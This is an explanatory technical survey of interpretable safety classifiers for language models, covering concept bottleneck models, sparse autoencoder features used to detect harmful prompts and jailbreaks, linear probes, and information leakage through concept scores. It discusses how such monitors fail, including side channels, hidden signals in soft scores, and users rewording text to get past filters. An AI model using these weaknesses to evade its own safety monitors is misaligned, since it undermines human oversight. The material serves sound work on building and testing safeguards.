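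A developer can choose named concepts first and train part of the network to match them, or train the network first and name the resulting features afterwards, based on the texts that activate them. A forum post, *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, argues for choosing the concepts first, noting that a search inside Claude 3 Sonnet found millions of features but only a handful related to safety. It proposes using a small number of labelled examples to reserve a place for each important concept during training, and leaving the rest of the network's internal space alone.

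### Concepts named before training

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) choose the concept names first. Earlier text bottlenecks asked a large language model about every concept in every text, which would have taken about 267 million questions for the largest dataset in this study. The researchers' classifier, CB-LLM, avoids these questions.

ChatGPT generates the concepts by listing properties typical of each class, with one prompt per class. For restaurant reviews, it might list "overpriced" for the negative class and "amazing flavors" for the positive class. The lists contain 208 to 476 concepts, depending on the dataset.

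Next, they score each training text against each concept by comparing their embeddings. This took about 1.6 hours for a dataset of 560,000 texts, while labeling 1,000 texts with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took 8.8 hours.

The researchers then correct the scores using the class labels. A concept keeps its score if the score is positive and ChatGPT listed the concept under the text's own class. Otherwise the score becomes 0.

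The researchers add a new layer with one output per concept on top of a pretrained language model, and train both the layer and the model to match the corrected scores. They then fit a linear decision head to the outputs, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. The head ignores negative outputs, because it is unclear whether a negative number for "overpriced" means that the review doesn't discuss the price or that it calls the food cheap.

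CB-LLM classifies a new text by passing it through the language model, the concept layer and the head, without using ChatGPT or the separate embedding model. The head receives only the concept scores, so CB-LLM is a true bottleneck. On four datasets of reviews, news and encyclopaedia entries, its accuracy was between 94.1% and 99.3%, within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary fine-tuned model on every dataset and slightly higher on two.

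The correction step accounts for much of this performance, since accuracy was about 3.5 points lower on average without it. It probably removes many bad matches between embeddings, but it also changes what the concept labels mean, because it uses each text's correct class. Suppose a developer applied it to harmful text, and ChatGPT listed "discusses a weapon" under the unsafe class. The correction would set W to 0 for every safe text, including a history of the crossbow. Training would then push the detector to give a high score only to texts that discuss a weapon and are unsafe. The detector would be making the moral judgement, as it does with interpretive concepts, but the concept would keep its factual name.

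The trained layer does not seem to copy the corrected labels completely. In one example, a customer praises the lobster tails but complains about the price, and CB-LLM classifies the review as negative. The concept "Amazing flavors" still gets a positive score, although the correction would set it to 0 for any negative review in the training data.

Sun and colleagues also asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each concept's name fitted the texts that activated it most. The average was 4.12, against 2.75 for a bottleneck trained on Llama 3's labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset. This is encouraging, but the test probably wouldn't reveal the problem with the correction. The texts that scored highest for "discusses a weapon" would all discuss weapons, so raters would have no reason to object that harmless texts about weapons were missing.

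### The side channel in the text generator

Sun and colleagues built a second version of CB-LLM that writes text. A few named concepts cannot carry all the information needed to choose the next word, so this version has a second layer of unnamed outputs alongside the concept layer. The final layer uses both:

next-token scores = F(concept outputs, unnamed outputs).

The generation version therefore keeps a side channel. Two texts with identical concept scores can still lead to different words, so the bottleneck's guarantee no longer applies.

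The final layer may rely on the unnamed outputs and ignore the concepts. To prevent this, the researchers train a linear classifier to predict the concepts from the unnamed outputs, while training the unnamed layer to make those predictions as uninformative as possible. They discard the classifier after training.

To test the effect, they set one concept output to 100 and the others to 0, then generated text. The table shows how often another model judged that the text belonged to the chosen class.

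| Dataset | Classes | With this extra training | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2: film reviews | 2 | 82% | 57% |
| Yelp: business reviews | 2 | 95% | 69% |
| AG News: news topics | 4 | 85% | 52% |
| DBpedia: encyclopaedia topics | 14 | 76% | 21% |

The extra training clearly makes the named outputs matter more, but it doesn't close the side channel. The unnamed layer could still encode a concept in a way that a linear classifier can't detect. The training also targets only the named concepts, so any other property of the text can still pass through the unnamed layer, and the model needs this to write fluently. For example, if no concept covers private addresses, the training does nothing to keep an address out of the unnamed layer.

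The toxicity experiment used the same design. The researchers trained a chatbot based on Llama 3 on two datasets, ToxicDPOqa and toxic-chat, and gave it four named outputs. Two indicate whether the user's request is benign or harmful, and the other two make the response benign or toxic. The chatbot classified 99.96% of test requests correctly, and its responses followed the chosen setting 91.37% of the time.

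The detection figure is so high that the way the data were assembled may partly explain it. If most harmful requests came from one dataset and most benign ones from the other, the chatbot could tell them apart by style. Testing it on requests from a third source would show whether it does. About one in twelve responses did not follow the setting, which is a lot for a safety control. Anyone with access to the outputs can also choose the toxic setting.

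These four concepts also explain very little, since "the request is harmful" is the verdict itself. The chatbot can show which words raised the score, such as "kill" and "people", but the same words appear in many harmless questions about history.

### Features named after training

Ranjbar and colleagues get their unlabelled features by attaching a small module, called a gated concept adapter, to several layers of a pretrained language model. At each of these layers, the module turns a token's activations into a short list of feature scores, then multiplies each score by a gate between 0 and 1, much as the Speech Concept Bottleneck Model does with its adjectives.

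The model averages the gated scores over the tokens, giving more weight to some tokens than others, and combines the averages from the different layers. For a label such as "threat", the contribution of one feature at one layer is

support = a × c × w,

where a is the weight on that layer, c is the feature's average score, and w is the head's weight for the feature. The contributions add up to the score for the label, apart from a constant. Training rewards correct labels and penalises features that are active too often or that duplicate one another.

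The language model's activations continue from layer to layer without passing through the features, but the decision head never receives them directly. The full model is therefore a bottleneck in the sense of y = f(g(x)), where g includes the whole language model.

Adding the bottleneck to the language model slightly lowered its F1 on a large set of online comments. For toxicity, F1 fell from 0.716 to 0.708. Averaged over six labels, including threats and insults, it fell from 0.594 to 0.579.

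The loss was larger on a harder task, choosing from 28 emotions to label short texts. Macro-F1 fell from 0.523 to 0.459, mostly because of the rare emotions. Performance would probably fall similarly on rare kinds of harm. A variant that added the features to a language model already trained on the task, without changing that model, recovered most of the loss, reaching 0.509.

The researchers name the features later, using three language models. Two each propose a name based on the phrases and examples that activate a feature most, along with contrasting phrases, and the third acts as referee. A feature's score can be positive or negative, so each direction gets its own name. The researchers then audit 100 features per task to check whether the collected evidence supports the names.

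An audit like this can reject a name that the language models made up, but it reveals much less about how the feature behaves on texts outside the collected evidence. If the strongest examples of a feature are all insults, "insult" is a well-supported name, but the feature may also respond to harsh criticism of a film. Ranjbar and colleagues report false alarms caused by strongly dismissive language. They warn that a plausible name can mislead people when the evidence for it is weak, and that some features may have no clean name at all.

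Features can be useful even without good names. Classifiers of toxic comments often flag comments merely for mentioning a religious or ethnic group. Ranjbar and colleagues tried to reduce this by freezing a trained model and learning a multiplier for each feature, plus a small correction to each label's score. They trained these adjustments to keep the original toxicity predictions while reducing both false alarms on comments that mention a group and the change in score when one group's name replaces another's.

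That change in score fell by nearly half, from 0.448 to 0.236 on average. The model also got better at ranking toxic comments that mention no group above harmless comments that mention one. But F1 fell from 0.708 to 0.698, and the model got worse at ranking toxic comments that mention a group above harmless comments that don't. The classifier now gives some abuse aimed at these groups a lower toxicity score.

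Training set all the multipliers, so nobody had to identify which features represented identity. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a developer can use the features to change the model's behaviour, but it doesn't test whether the features are named correctly.

### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike the gated adapters, which learn features for a particular task, a sparse autoencoder learns them from a language model's activations alone. It is trained to convert a list of activations into a much longer list in which nearly every number is zero, and then to reconstruct the original list from the longer one. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model.

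The longer list is necessary because a network appears to represent more concepts than a layer has activations, by giving the concepts overlapping directions. Researchers call this superposition. A single activation may then help represent many unrelated concepts, and researchers hope that each entry in the longer list will correspond to only one concept.

*NExT-Guard* (2026) uses a common version. If h is the list of activations, the encoder computes

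z = TopK(W(h − b)),

where W is a table of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then adds up a learned direction dⱼ for each feature that remains:

ĥ = b + Σ zⱼdⱼ.

Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. Other versions, such as the one in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), keep the list sparse by penalising the size of its entries. Neither training objective contains concept names or harm labels.

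Aswal and Hudelot's LLMSymGuard, whose features were hard to name, uses a sparse autoencoder to expand 2,048 activations from the first layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model into 8,192 features. The researchers kept 134 of these, and 131 responded strongly to prompts about "illegal and dangerous activities". That category covers a large share of the data, which partly explains why so many features responded to it.

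The choice of layer may be another reason. The first layer does little to combine words into meanings, so its features may depend heavily on individual words. The autoencoder was also trained on only about 1.2 million tokens of text. Aswal and Hudelot present the system as a proof of concept and plan to study other layers.

They compared several blocking rules with two existing safeguards, the language model's own refusals and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier of the same size:

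| Rule or safeguard | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 134 features fires | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| At least K features fire | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| Best rule | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| Total firing exceeds a threshold | 70.0% | 23.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.2% | 0% |
| The language model's own refusals | 21.6% | 1.6% |

Aswal and Hudelot rank these by subtracting the percentage of harmless prompts blocked from the percentage of harmful prompts caught, which puts their best rule well ahead of Llama Guard 3. This gives the two percentages equal weight, which is odd for most products, where harmless prompts are far more common. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, the best rule catches about 79 of them and blocks about 2,140 harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 catches about 39 and blocks hardly any harmless ones, so few developers would choose the features.

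### Comparison with plain probes

A developer with access to the activations could also train a linear probe on them without the autoencoder, so a probe is the baseline for judging how well the features detect harm. The features are computed from h, so they cannot contain more information about the text than h does. They could still make that information easier for a simple classifier to use, but only experiments can show whether they do.

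In October 2024, Anthropic tested classifiers built on dictionary learning features, using harmful and harmless prompts related to biological weapons. *Using dictionary learning features as classifiers* found that these classifiers could compete with probes on the raw activations. It also called the raw activations a strong baseline that may be preferable when performance matters more than the specific benefits of features. The team asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting, so they are weak evidence either way.

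Rahman's *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* made a broader comparison, testing eight detection methods on six datasets and four language models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Sparse autoencoder features were worse than linear probes at detecting jailbreaks on every model. They were still worse with other layers, larger autoencoders or nonlinear classifiers.

Rahman blames the reconstruction objective. This is plausible, because an autoencoder reconstructs activations best by preserving what makes up most of them. If the difference between a jailbreak and an ordinary request is only a small part of the activations, losing it barely affects the reconstruction. A probe trained on labelled jailbreaks, by contrast, is trained to detect that difference.

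Some results are more favourable to features. *NExT-Guard* reports that monitoring features works better than safeguards trained on labelled data. This is compatible with Rahman's result, since features could beat those safeguards and still lose to a probe on the same activations. *Resilient Multi-Concept Steering in LLMs via Enhanced Sparse "Conditioned" Autoencoders* assigns names such as "toxicity" to particular features during training, and reports much better detection than with ordinary autoencoders. This suggests that labels help, and labels are also the main advantage of a probe.

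An autoencoder can miss a concept that the language model represents, so a missing feature is weak evidence that the concept is absent. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues trained autoencoders on synthetic data whose true structure they knew. Each type of autoencoder makes assumptions about how a network encodes concepts, and it failed to recover concepts that didn't fit them. A developer who searches for a "threatens a person" feature and finds nothing may be using the wrong type of autoencoder.

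On this evidence, a developer who has labels for a concept should probably start with a probe. Probes can also form part of a bottleneck. If the developer trains one probe per named concept and gives the decision head only the probes' scores, the verdict depends only on those scores. This addresses Koh and colleagues' objection that a finished network's prediction may not depend on what a probe finds. Sparse autoencoders seem more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label, provided somebody then checks what the features mean.

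### What switching off a feature shows

Ranjbar and colleagues tested switching off features on comments that the model had correctly labelled toxic. Setting the features that most supported that label to zero lowered the probability of toxicity by 0.347 on average. Setting an equal number of random features to zero, as a control, lowered it by 0.003.

The decision head therefore uses the features the method picks out. The gap is less impressive than it looks, though, because the model's design makes a large gap very likely. As long as the layer weights stay fixed, a label's score is the sum of the features' contributions, so removing the largest positive contributions must lower that score.

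The control is also weak. On average, only about 22 features were noticeably active in a comment, and ten features accounted for 96% of the total activation. Most randomly chosen features were already close to zero, so setting them to zero changed almost nothing. Choosing random features from the active ones would be a harder test.

The running example shows both effects. When only W and I are present, removing I, which contributes most, lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.08. Removing T changes nothing because T is already 0. These numbers would be the same even if the detector for I responded only to numbered lists.

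A larger gap doesn't mean that the features are easier to interpret either. Ranjbar and colleagues trained their model with and without the penalties that encourage sparse, distinct features. The table shows how much more the probability fell when they removed the most supportive features than when they removed random ones.

| Task | Features taken from | With penalties | Without penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
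| Emotions | several layers | 0.282 | 0.368 |
| Emotions | final layer only | 0.395 | 0.479 |
| News topics | several layers | 0.395 | 0.049 |

On emotions, the gap was larger without the penalties, even though the features duplicated one another more. On news topics, the gap was smaller without them. The researchers conclude that the gap measures how much the head relies on the chosen features, but doesn't prove that each feature is a clean concept or that the named concepts fully explain the prediction.

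Checking whether a concept's name is accurate requires looking at the texts as well as the scores. Sun and colleagues did a simple version of this with CB-LLM. They switched off the concept "overpriced", which changed 2,726 restaurant and business reviews from negative to positive, and then asked a separate language model whether each of those reviews described something as overpriced. It found that 2,162 (79%) clearly did. The other 564 classifications had also depended on the "overpriced" score, although the second model found no clear complaint about price in those reviews. Some of these may be the second model's mistakes, and a few hundred human judgements would show how many.

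## Testing for information hidden in concept scores

Sun and colleagues' "overpriced" score determined the classification of 564 reviews in which a second model found no clear complaint about price. If the second model was right, the score leaked, meaning it carried other information that the decision head used to classify those reviews. Even perfect concept accuracy does not rule out leakage.

Most of the evidence on leakage comes from images and artificial data. It shows how leakage arises and how to test for it, but not how much leakage occurs in classifiers that detect harmful text.

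### A hidden signal in a low score

Suppose that none of 1,000 texts gives usable instructions, so the true value of I is 0 for all of them. Of these, 200 are unsafe for another reason, such as revealing somebody's home address. The detector for I gives these 200 a score of 0.10 and the other 800 a score of 0.02. With a cut-off at 0.5, every hard score is 0, which is correct for all 1,000 texts.

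The hard score is the same for every text, so it says nothing about the verdict. The soft score reveals the verdict completely, since a text is unsafe exactly when its score is above, say, 0.06. Information theory measures the difference in bits. Without the score, the uncertainty about the verdict is

−0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 = 0.72 bits.

With the soft score, no uncertainty remains. The soft score therefore carries 0.72 bits about the verdict, and the hard score carries none.

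A decision head can use the gap by giving it a large weight. If s is the score for I, then logistic(−6 + 100s) gives the unsafe texts a probability of 0.98 and the others 0.02. The classifier then blocks texts that contain no instructions, for a reason none of its concepts describes, but an auditor who reads the weight will conclude that it is strict about instructions.

Joint training encourages this hidden signal because it updates the detector to improve the verdict. If no other score separates the two groups, the signal reduces the average verdict loss from 0.50 to 0.02. Raising the scores of the 200 unsafe texts from 0.02 to 0.10 adds only 0.017 to the average concept loss. The signal therefore lowers the total loss unless the concept loss has a weight of about 28 or more.

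### The discovery of leakage

Two 2021 papers drew attention to the problem. Margeloiu and colleagues found leakage in jointly trained models. They also traced which parts of an image each detector relied on, and found that an accurate detector may use parts unrelated to its concept. Mahinpei and colleagues, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, then found leakage in sequentially trained models, where the detector is trained without the verdict.

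*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes the second experiment, by Mahinpei and colleagues. A model had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". Mahinpei and colleagues removed every 3 and 4 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image. The model should have done no better than a coin toss, but it was right about 69% of the time.

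Lockhart and colleagues explain this geometrically. A detector learns a boundary between inputs with the concept and inputs without it, and its soft score depends on how far an input lies from that boundary. Two groups on the same side can lie at different distances, so the head can separate them. The same could happen with text. A post that reveals an address may include directions to the house, which would give it a slightly higher score for "gives usable instructions" than an ordinary post, even though nobody trained the detector to find addresses.

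They tested the explanation on artificial data points with a concept designed to be useless for predicting the label. Soft scores still gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 49.5% for hard scores. In their own version of the digit task, the figures were 67.3% and 50.5%.

They also ran the digit task with the 3s and 4s left in. Perfect concept labels determine the answer for those two digits, about 20% of the images, but the model must guess on the rest, so its expected accuracy is limited to about 60%. Hard scores reached 59.6%, almost exactly this limit. Soft scores reached 64.2%, which is possible only if they carry information that the two concepts do not contain.

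### How hard scores can leak

Researchers disagree about whether hard scores prevent leakage. Lockhart and colleagues hold that converting scores to 0 or 1 prevents it completely. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, say that a model with hard scores and separately trained parts cannot leak, by definition. But Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, cite Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that hard scores still leak, though less.

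The disagreement is partly about what counts as leakage. A hard score cannot carry small differences, such as that between 0.02 and 0.10, but it can still carry information through its errors. Suppose the detector wrongly marks I = 1 for 100 of the 200 unsafe texts in the example and for none of the safe ones. Its concept accuracy is still 90%, but its hard score carries 0.27 bits about the verdict, although the true concept carries none. Such errors can add up across several detectors, because ten hard scores can sort texts into 1,024 groups.

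Independent training fits the head to the true concept labels, so the head cannot learn from such errors, though it can still benefit from them by accident. If some of the 100 texts also mention a weapon, the running example's head gives them a probability of 0.73 and correctly blocks them, but for the wrong reason. With soft scores, an independently trained head is also less sensitive to small differences in score. At the running example's weight of 3.5, the difference between scores of 0.02 and 0.10 multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by only about 1.3, so it matters only for texts already near the cut-off.

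### Two kinds of leakage and two measures

Parisini and colleagues distinguish leakage about the verdict from leakage about other concepts. They define both using mutual information, I(A; B), the number of bits by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Here C is the true label of a concept, Ĉ is its score, and Y is the correct verdict.

Concept-task leakage occurs when the score carries more information about the verdict than the true label does:

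I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).

In the example, the left side is 0.72 and the right side is 0.

Interconcept leakage occurs when the score for one concept carries more information about another concept than their true labels carry about each other. If the detector for I gave texts about weapons higher scores than the real connection between weapons and instructions explains, the head could get information about weapons from the score for I. A reviewer who set W to 0 would then remove only part of the weapon's effect.

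Missing concepts are one cause of leakage, but Parisini and colleagues show that leakage can also occur when the concept list is complete. In their artificial task, the label is "yes" if either of two concepts is present. With moderate weight on the concept loss, joint training produced scores for the first concept that also varied with the second concept and with the label. With very little weight on the concept loss, the scores followed the label more closely than the concept they were meant to represent.

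Parisini and colleagues turn these comparisons into two scores, one for each kind of leakage. They report that the scores strongly predict how a model's accuracy changes when people correct its concepts.

Comparing totals can miss leakage. Suppose the detector for I ignores instructions and responds to profanity, and profanity predicts the verdict exactly as well as instructions do. The two sides of the inequality are then equal, so the comparison shows no concept-task leakage, even though none of the score's information about the verdict comes from its concept. Low concept accuracy would expose this extreme case, but a detector that loses a little information about instructions and gains a little about profanity is harder to catch.

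Makonnen and colleagues avoid this problem by asking what the scores add once the true labels are known:

leakage = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C).

Here C and Ĉ stand for all the labels and all the scores together, and H is the remaining uncertainty about the verdict. To estimate the two terms, researchers train one classifier on the true labels alone and another on the true labels and the scores, then compare their average losses on new data. Both classifiers need calibrated probabilities, since overconfidence distorts the estimate of uncertainty.

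They checked the measure on artificial data in which they controlled how much extra information entered the scores. The estimates generally fell as this leakage fell, and they were steadier with more data and less noise. Of the three classifiers tested, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, gave the most reliable results. A few estimates were negative, although the true quantity cannot be, so a small positive estimate may also be noise.

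Neither measure separates leakage from legitimate uncertainty. A detector may give 0.5 to texts written in vague or coded language, and such language may be more common in unsafe texts. The score then reflects real doubt about the concept, but it also helps predict the verdict. Wrong concept labels cause a similar problem. If an annotator overlooked the instructions in a text and the detector found them, the score adds correct information about the named concept, but both measures can count it as leakage.

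### Whether a bottleneck restricts information

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. Training requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. A real number can have as many digits as necessary, so in the worst case a single score could encode the entire input and still predict its concept perfectly.

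The title slightly overstates the point, since texts with equal scores still get equal verdicts. But the scores can encode much more than the concepts they are named for.

Some designs widen the path deliberately. In a concept embedding model, the detector produces two lists of numbers for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". If the probability that the concept is present is p, the head receives the mixture

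p × (list for "present") + (1 − p) × (list for "absent").

Both lists depend on the input, so they can carry information about it beyond the concept itself. Skirzyński and colleagues used lists of 16 numbers in their synthetic benchmark. At that size, a model with 12 concepts shows a reviewer 12 probabilities but passes 192 numbers to the head. Parisini and colleagues argue that embedding models therefore still trade interpretability for accuracy.

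A side channel goes further by giving the head information that belongs to no concept. Hybrid models, such as the version of CB-LLM that generates text, do this by adding unnamed scores to the named ones. The named scores could be perfect and free of leakage while the head's output is based on the unnamed ones.

### A near-zero leakage score without a bottleneck

Skirzyński and colleagues' benchmark includes a clear case of this, in which the task is to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types, "Glorps" and "Drents", using features such as head or foot shape. The researchers wrote the rule that determines the type, so they know which concepts matter and what a detector should report.

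They computed Parisini and colleagues' two scores for four kinds of model, using one training run of each:

| Model | What the head receives | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | one value per concept | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings | a list of numbers per concept | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic embeddings | a list drawn from a distribution for each concept | 0.108 | 0.041 |
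| Energy-based model | an encoding of the image, until somebody corrects a concept | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model, which trains concept detection and label prediction together, has by far the lowest leakage. But it predicts the label directly from the image and uses the concepts only after a person has corrected one. Its concept scores don't need to carry extra information, because the label prediction doesn't use them. Low leakage therefore shows that the concept scores contain little extra information, but not whether the predicted label depends on them.

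The benchmark also shows that a model can contain leaked information without using it much. The training robots had only six of the ten possible foot types, and the models learned a separate concept for each of the six. For a robot with one of the other four types, every foot concept is false, so the concept list doesn't show whether its feet are pointed or flat. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a small classifier to recover this from the concept embeddings, and it was at least 99% accurate. The embedding model's own head was not trained on such robots and made little use of the information. Its accuracy was 71% to 83% on robots with the four new foot types, compared with 90% to 91% on the rest.

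A developer needs to know what information the concept scores contain, whether the head uses that information, and whether the head gets information about the text from any other source.

### Remedies and their costs

Leakage can push a classifier's error below the completeness limit, the lowest error possible with perfect concept scores. Removing leakage takes away that advantage, so how much accuracy a remedy loses depends largely on how much the concept list leaves out. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports results on a version of the bird task with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A model with separately trained parts and no side channel identified 47.6% of the species, while a model with a large side channel identified 73.3%.

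Hard scores are the simplest remedy, but they also discard legitimate uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues tried to keep the uncertainty by using Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the detector many times with different neurons switched off at random. They converted each run's score to 0 or 1 and averaged the results, so a score of 0.7 means that 70% of the runs found the concept. The table shows accuracy on some of their tasks:

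| Task | Soft scores | Hard scores | Average of hard scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points, useless concept | 85.6% | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Odd or even, no 3s or 4s | 67.3% | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| Odd or even, all digits | 64.2% | 59.6% | 59.8% |
| Artificial points, doubt about the concept reveals the label | 99.7% | 51.9% | 95.2% |

In the first two rows, hard scores remove accuracy that the concepts could not have provided. In the last row, they remove accuracy that came from genuine uncertainty about the concepts, and averaging hard scores over several runs restores most of it. Averaging soft scores did not have the same benefit, since accuracy on the first task was still 83.7%. The method suits a safety classifier with a small detector, but running a large language model many times for every text would be expensive.

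An information penalty keeps the scores soft and restricts what they can contain. Almudévar and colleagues give each concept a fixed target, +3 if present and −3 if absent, and penalise the squared distance between the detector's output and the target. They also add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each output. The outputs are log-odds, so the probabilities 0.10 and 0.02 from the example become −2.2 and −3.9. The penalty pulls both towards −3, and the noise makes any remaining difference harder to read.

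This penalty addresses the cause of leakage directly, but the developer must choose its weight. If the weight is too low, some of the hidden signal remains. A high weight also suppresses legitimate uncertainty, because the target is +3 or −3 even for a vague text. The penalty also relies on the concept labels, so it trains the scores to repeat the annotators' mistakes.

Modelling the correlations between concepts recovers some of the information that hard scores lose. Autoregressive models, for example, predict the concepts one at a time and use earlier predictions to make later ones. Suppose a coded message has a 50% chance of containing both a weapon and instructions, and a 50% chance of containing neither. A model that treats the two concepts as independent assigns a probability of 25% to each of the four combinations, and the running example's head then gives an average probability of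 0.30. A model that captures the correlation assigns 50% to each of the two real possibilities, and the average is 0.37.

The head still receives only lists of zeros and ones, so it cannot use small differences in the scores. Better estimates of the combinations can make the verdict more accurate when the detectors are unsure, but they cannot make up for a missing concept.

### A defence of leakage

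Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Most concept lists are incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can identify every important concept in advance. A head that receives only pure concept scores must then make errors that a less restricted model would avoid, and he doubts that users will accept those errors for the sake of interpretability. He concludes that a useful model must let the missing information through, and that researchers should control where it goes.

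He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. First, the model's representation must contain a residual, separate from the named concepts, that supplies the information about the label that the concepts lack. Second, the useful information about each concept must stay in the part of the representation that changes when somebody corrects that concept. A correction then has the intended effect and leaves the residual intact.

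To encourage this, he adds a second verdict loss to training, computed after setting every named concept to its true value. The model already has the correct concepts at that point, so it can reduce this loss further only by putting other useful information in the residual. In symbols, with R for the residual, the lowest achievable loss is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

Training cannot change the first term on the right, so minimising the loss maximises the information that the residual adds. The proof assumes that the named concepts and the residual are already separate. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that training will separate them, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions and using a concept where it is already encoded should be simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

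His main experiment, on the 22-concept bird task, used the hybrid model that identified 73.3% of the species. This model had 22 named scores and 500 unnamed ones. Its named scores matched the concepts almost as well as those of the model without a side channel. Correcting the named scores raised the hybrid model's accuracy, which was higher than the other model's when averaged over different numbers of corrections.

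He also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about the same as between two training runs of the model without a side channel (4.5). When the hybrid model was trained without the extra loss, only 2.0 matched. He takes this as strong evidence that the hybrid model uses the concepts in much the same way, and asks in what sense it is less interpretable. A model with no leakage can't fully explain the correct answer either if its concepts are incomplete.

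The experiment is good evidence that people can correct a model despite leakage. The comparison of weights is less convincing because it covers only the five largest for each species, and hundreds of small weights on unnamed scores can together outweigh those five. These small weights evidently matter here, since the hybrid model must have correctly identified at least 49% of the birds that the other model got wrong.

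Concept scores that don't fully explain the correct answer may still fully explain the model's answer. For example, a model without leakage may give the wrong verdict on a text that reveals an address, but its scores still account for that verdict. If a model has a residual, its scores may not account for the verdict even when the verdict is right.

For a safety classifier, the defence is strongest when the developer mainly wants an accurate filter and uses the concepts to help reviewers correct it. It also supports using a residual during development to find gaps in the vocabulary. A developer can compute each verdict with and without the residual and read the texts where the two disagree, since the named concepts are not enough for those texts.

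The defence does not apply when an organisation must give the real reason for blocking a text, because that reason may have come from the residual. It also does not apply when an auditor wants to rule out the influence of a writer's dialect, because dialect can affect the verdict directly through the residual.

Espinosa Zarlenga also sets aside two safety concerns, shortcuts and changes in the data, which he considers legitimate but says affect neural networks in general. Designers of safety classifiers can't set them aside, because users change their wording to get past the classifier and new kinds of harm appear. For example, the embeddings for the robots with unfamiliar feet contained the missing information, but the head had not learned to use it for cases outside the training data.

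### A test procedure

A developer can test a finished classifier on a few hundred texts, or preferably a few thousand, that people have carefully labeled for both the concepts and the verdict. None of the texts should come from the training data.

The first check is for a side channel, since leakage measures can miss one. The developer gives the head the concept scores from one text while the rest of the system processes a second text. In a true bottleneck, the verdict is always the one the first text would get on its own. If changing the second text ever changes the verdict, the head is getting information from outside the concept scores.

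The developer next compares hard and soft scores by replacing each soft score with the detector's own yes-or-no answer and running the same head again. Skirzyński and colleagues did this on the robots whose predictions were most likely to change. When software had chosen or labelled the concepts, a bottleneck's accuracy on these robots fell by 5 to 11 percentage points, although the replacement changed none of its answers about the concepts. The ordinary bottleneck with accurately labelled concepts lost no accuracy, and the embedding model lost 16 to 18 points.

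Accuracy may fall because the head was not trained on zeros and ones, so the developer should also fit a new head to the hard scores. If the new head does as well as the original, the classifier can use hard scores without losing accuracy. If it does worse, the soft scores contain useful information that the hard scores lack, which may be leakage or uncertainty about the concepts. Fitting a flexible head to the true concept labels helps distinguish the two. If the labels are accurate and the soft scores still give clearly better verdicts than the labels do, as in the digit task, uncertainty about the concepts cannot explain all of the difference.

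The last step, following Makonnen and colleagues, is to measure how much information each soft score adds about the verdict beyond the true concept labels. The developer trains one classifier to predict the verdict from the true labels alone, then trains others that also receive one of the scores. The drop in average loss on held-out texts when a score is added, divided by ln 2 if the loss uses natural logarithms, is that score's leakage in bits. It is also worth training a classifier on the true labels and all the scores, because several scores together may contain information that none contains alone.

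A control shows how large an estimate could arise by chance. The developer shuffles the scores among texts that have the same true concept labels, which breaks any link between the scores and the verdict beyond those labels, and repeats the measurement. For the 1,000 texts at the start, ideal classifiers would give these results:

| Information given to the classifier | Remaining uncertainty | Leakage |
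|---|---|---|
| True label of I | 0.72 bits | |
| True label and hard score | 0.72 bits | 0 bits |
| True label and soft score | 0 bits | 0.72 bits |
| True label and shuffled soft score | about 0.72 bits | about 0 bits |

When a score adds much more than its shuffled version, the developer still has to find out what the extra information is. A detailed recipe might get 0.95 for "gives usable instructions" and a rough outline 0.60, although the true label is 1 for both. The difference reflects how usable the instructions are, which the concept's name arguably covers, but the name does not cover the extra information in the private-address example. Reading pairs of texts with the same true labels but different scores is the most direct way to tell whether the name covers what the detector has picked up.

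## Testing whether a concept means what its name says

A score can be accurate on test data and free of hidden information, yet respond to something other than the concept it is named after. Suppose a detector for "threatens a person" responds only to profanity. Profanity is then a shortcut, a cue that goes along with threats in the data but isn't a threat. Take 1,000 invented comments:

| | Profanity | No profanity |
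|---|---|---|
| Threat | 95 | 5 |
| No threat | 10 | 890 |

The detector gives a hard score of 1 to every comment with profanity. It classifies 985 of the 1,000 comments correctly, it finds 95% of the threats, and about 90% of its alarms are correct. If the verdict depends on threats and not on profanity, a leakage test also finds no problem, because the score adds no information about the verdict beyond the true threat label.

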